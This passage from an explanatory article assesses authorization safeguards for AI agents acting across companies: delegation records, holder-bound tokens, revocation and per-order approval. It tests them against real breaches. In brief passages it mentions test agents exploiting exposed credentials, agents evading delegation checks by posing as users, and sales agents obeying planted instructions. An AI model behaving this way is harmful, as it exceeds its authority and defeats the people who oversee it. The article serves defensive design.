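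The signed-records draft recommends limiting a delegation chain to five steps, which keeps tokens small and gives the recipient less to verify. The limit doesn't make any step safer, and a company that needs a sixth step can start a new chain with a fresh approval, which hides the connection between the two chains.

A service can tie a token to a secret key that only the token's rightful holder has. With each request, the agent signs a small proof with the key, and the service checks that the proof matches the token, so someone who copies only the token can't use it. Schwenkschuster and colleagues recommend such tokens but acknowledge that bearer tokens, which lack this protection, are still the most common type. Companies also have to check that the protection is in place. Under the identity-assertion draft, an identity provider could ignore the agent's key and return an unprotected grant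 without warning, so Parecki and colleagues advise the agent to inspect the grant it receives.

**Lifetime.** Liu and colleagues recommend that delegated tokens last 5 to 15 minutes, but the sample token in their draft lasts 45. A short lifetime helps only if a thief can't obtain a replacement token and needs more time than the token lasts. The intruders at Cloudflare did not need more time than that.

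**Revocation.** If the buyer withdraws the original approval, every token that came from it should stop working. The carrier can check this by asking the issuing server about each step of the chain before it accepts a booking. For a five-step chain, that could take five extra calls to servers at several companies. Liu and colleagues concede that this may be impractical and let companies rely on short token lifetimes combined with notifications instead.

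The OpenID Foundation's standard for such notifications, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines eight kinds of event, such as a cancelled session or a changed credential, that one company's systems can report to another's. The standard left companies many technical choices, so a working group wrote a stricter version to help their systems work together. According to DeCock, the foundation's members were due to vote on the stricter version between September 26 and October 10, 2026.

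Cloudflare waited three days to learn that the Drift breach affected it, a delay that notifications could have prevented. But notifications reach only companies that have arranged to receive them. The carrier might subscribe to the supplier's notices, for example, but it would get no news from the manufacturer or its software vendor unless the supplier passed it along.

### Would these safeguards have stopped the breaches?

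The table applies the safeguards to the main breaches under the optimistic assumption that each safeguard worked as designed and every company involved used it.

| Safeguard | Forged login statement (SolarWinds, Exchange) | Stolen token (Drift, Gainsight, Klue) | Broad grant (Context.ai and Vercel) | Exposed credential (Hugging Face) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed delegation records | No | No | No | Only if the service refused requests without one |
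| Identity provider's approval | No | Only by refusing the vendor | Yes, with a strict policy | No |
| Narrow scope | No | Would have reduced the loss | Would have reduced the loss | Would have reduced the loss |
| Token tied to its holder | No | Yes, unless the thief could also use the key | Yes, with the same exception | Yes, for the credentials |
| Short lifetime, no refresh token | No | Gainsight, yes; Drift, probably in part; Klue, no | Unclear | Probably, for older credentials |
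| Revocation notices | No | Only after someone noticed | Possibly, if Context.ai had sent one in March | Only after someone noticed |

#### Forged statements

The safeguards are least effective against a stolen signing key. An intruder with the key can forge the buyer's login and pose as the buyer before any delegation begins. In Liu and colleagues' design, the buyer's original approval has no delegation records, so the recipient would not notice anything missing from a forged one. The intruder could also tie the token to its own key and forge a new token whenever one expired.

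Asking the issuer about each token would help more, provided the issuer looks it up in a list of tokens it has issued and doesn't just check the signature again. This would extend Google's internal practice to other companies. The lookup would fail if the intruder could also add entries to the list.

A second signature protects against a thief who has only an authorization server's key, because the thief can't sign as the purchasing agent. But the carrier has to require that signature and get the agent's public key from a source the thief doesn't control. A thief who controls the source can supply a false key, as one would expect from Lampson and colleagues' analysis.

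#### Stolen tokens

Tying tokens to their holders would have helped Drift's customers the most, but the benefit depends on where the vendor keeps its keys. If Salesloft had stored the keys beside the tokens, the intruders could presumably have taken both. Security hardware can prevent anyone from copying a key, but an intruder inside the vendor's systems might still use it there. That would have been a particular problem at Klue, where the intruder's code ran inside the service that connected to customers. Customers could at least have ended the access by blocking that one service.

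Delegation records would not have stopped the thief. The customers had given Drift permission, so the records would have been accurate, and the thief would have presented them along with the token. The records could still have made the investigation easier by showing each customer which vendor's token had reached its data.

Short token lifetimes would have protected Drift's customers less than Gainsight's, because intruders who still had access to Salesloft's systems could have stolen new tokens when the old ones expired.

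#### Broad grants

The Vercel breach exposes a weakness in the rule that permissions may never grow. If the user grants everything at the start, every later agent can receive everything without breaking the rule. The useful decision is therefore how much the user grants at the start, before the first delegation.

The identity-assertion grant gives that decision to the employer. It would have protected Vercel only if Vercel had set a strict policy, which Google Workspace already allowed. The new grant's advantage is that one policy could cover many services.

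#### Exposed credentials

The credentials that OpenAI's test agents found would probably have been useless if they had been tied to their owners' keys or had expired quickly. Hugging Face could also have demanded a delegation record from every agent, but an agent can avoid that requirement by posing as an ordinary user.

These safeguards don't repair flawed software, which the agents also exploited, or stop a sales agent from following instructions planted in a message. A narrow scope might block the harmful action, but if the agent's job includes changing delivery addresses, the request would pass every check.

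### Orders in plain language

A scope such as "orders" cannot express the quantity, deadline or delivery address the buyer had in mind. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension replaces the single word with a structured description, and Liu and colleagues allow detailed policies in their delegation records.

More detail makes it harder to tell whether one permission is narrower than another. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, an agent with permission for "cart_op" delegates "inventory_check". A person might consider checking stock part of managing a shopping cart, but comparing the two labels in software wouldn't show that. For some policy languages, the comparison may be impossible to automate. The draft therefore lets the recipient rely on the authorization server's signature as evidence that the server already checked, which would again leave the carrier relying on another company.

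Structured permissions also don't help if the agent misunderstands the buyer and orders 4,000 housings instead of 400. The records would show where the wrong number entered the chain, which would help in a dispute over the surplus, but they wouldn't prevent the mistake.

Another early draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, would let the supplier require approval for a particular order. According to DeCock, the service that receives a request can refuse it and return a signed description of what the agent is trying to do. The agent passes the description on unchanged, and an authorization server finds the right person or department to approve it. The agent then receives a token for exactly that operation.

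This could have stopped the thief who used the manufacturer's stolen token to place an order. The supplier would have described the order and the new address to the manufacturer's buyer, who would have refused. It could also catch the extra zero. Because the supplier writes the description, a faulty or hijacked agent can't show the buyer a milder version.

The approval request has to go to someone the thief can't impersonate, and that person has to read it. An agent that works overnight may have to wait until morning for a reply. A supplier could limit the delay by asking only about new addresses or unusually large orders.

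### What a full chain reveals

A complete delegation history would show the carrier that the manufacturer buys from this supplier, which agents each company uses and perhaps what the order was for. The supplier may object, because a carrier or freight broker that knows its customers could approach them directly, and a rival that uses the same carrier might learn who they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a delegation chain exposes the full pattern of relationships between agents, which can be sensitive among competitors.

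Companies can withhold details from their partners. In a draft DeCock describes, a company keeps a detailed token for internal use and gives its partner only what the partner needs. Prasad and colleagues' partial-disclosure options serve a similar purpose, and Liu and colleagues suggest pseudonyms for users and agents. But the carrier can't check what the supplier has withheld. If it sees only "verified customer 17", it again has to trust the supplier's verification.

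For a routine delivery, that is probably acceptable. The signed-records draft includes a reference number for the user's original approval, though the number means nothing to outsiders. The carrier could keep the number and ask the manufacturer for the matching record if somebody disputed the freight bill. The manufacturer would have to keep those records and agree in advance to produce them. For an expensive load or a new address, the carrier has a good reason to ask for the names before the truck leaves.

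### Standards that only some companies use

The approval notice for IETF's *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains* lists eight implementations, a good number for a standard that isn't published yet. Four come from the login company Okta or its subsidiary Auth0, one is a basic test system, and one, from WSO2, has only some of the building blocks. The other two are Keycloak, a free login server, and Ping Identity. These implementations show that the method can be built, but they don't show that a typical supplier and carrier already use it with each other.

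Signed delegation records can be carried and checked along a whole chain only if every company in it supports them. If 60% of companies did (an invented figure) and partners were paired at random, the manufacturer, supplier and carrier would all support them in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, or about 22%, of chains. In the other chains, at least one company would drop or ignore the records. Large customers can improve those odds by requiring their suppliers to adopt a standard, though the cost falls hardest on small companies.

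The manufacturer and the supplier can use token exchange within their own systems before the drafts are final, shorten token lifetimes and tie tokens to their holders where their software allows it. The carrier would still learn little about the buyer, but a token stolen from one of the manufacturer's or supplier's vendors would be harder to use, and the carrier would face fewer fraudulent bookings.
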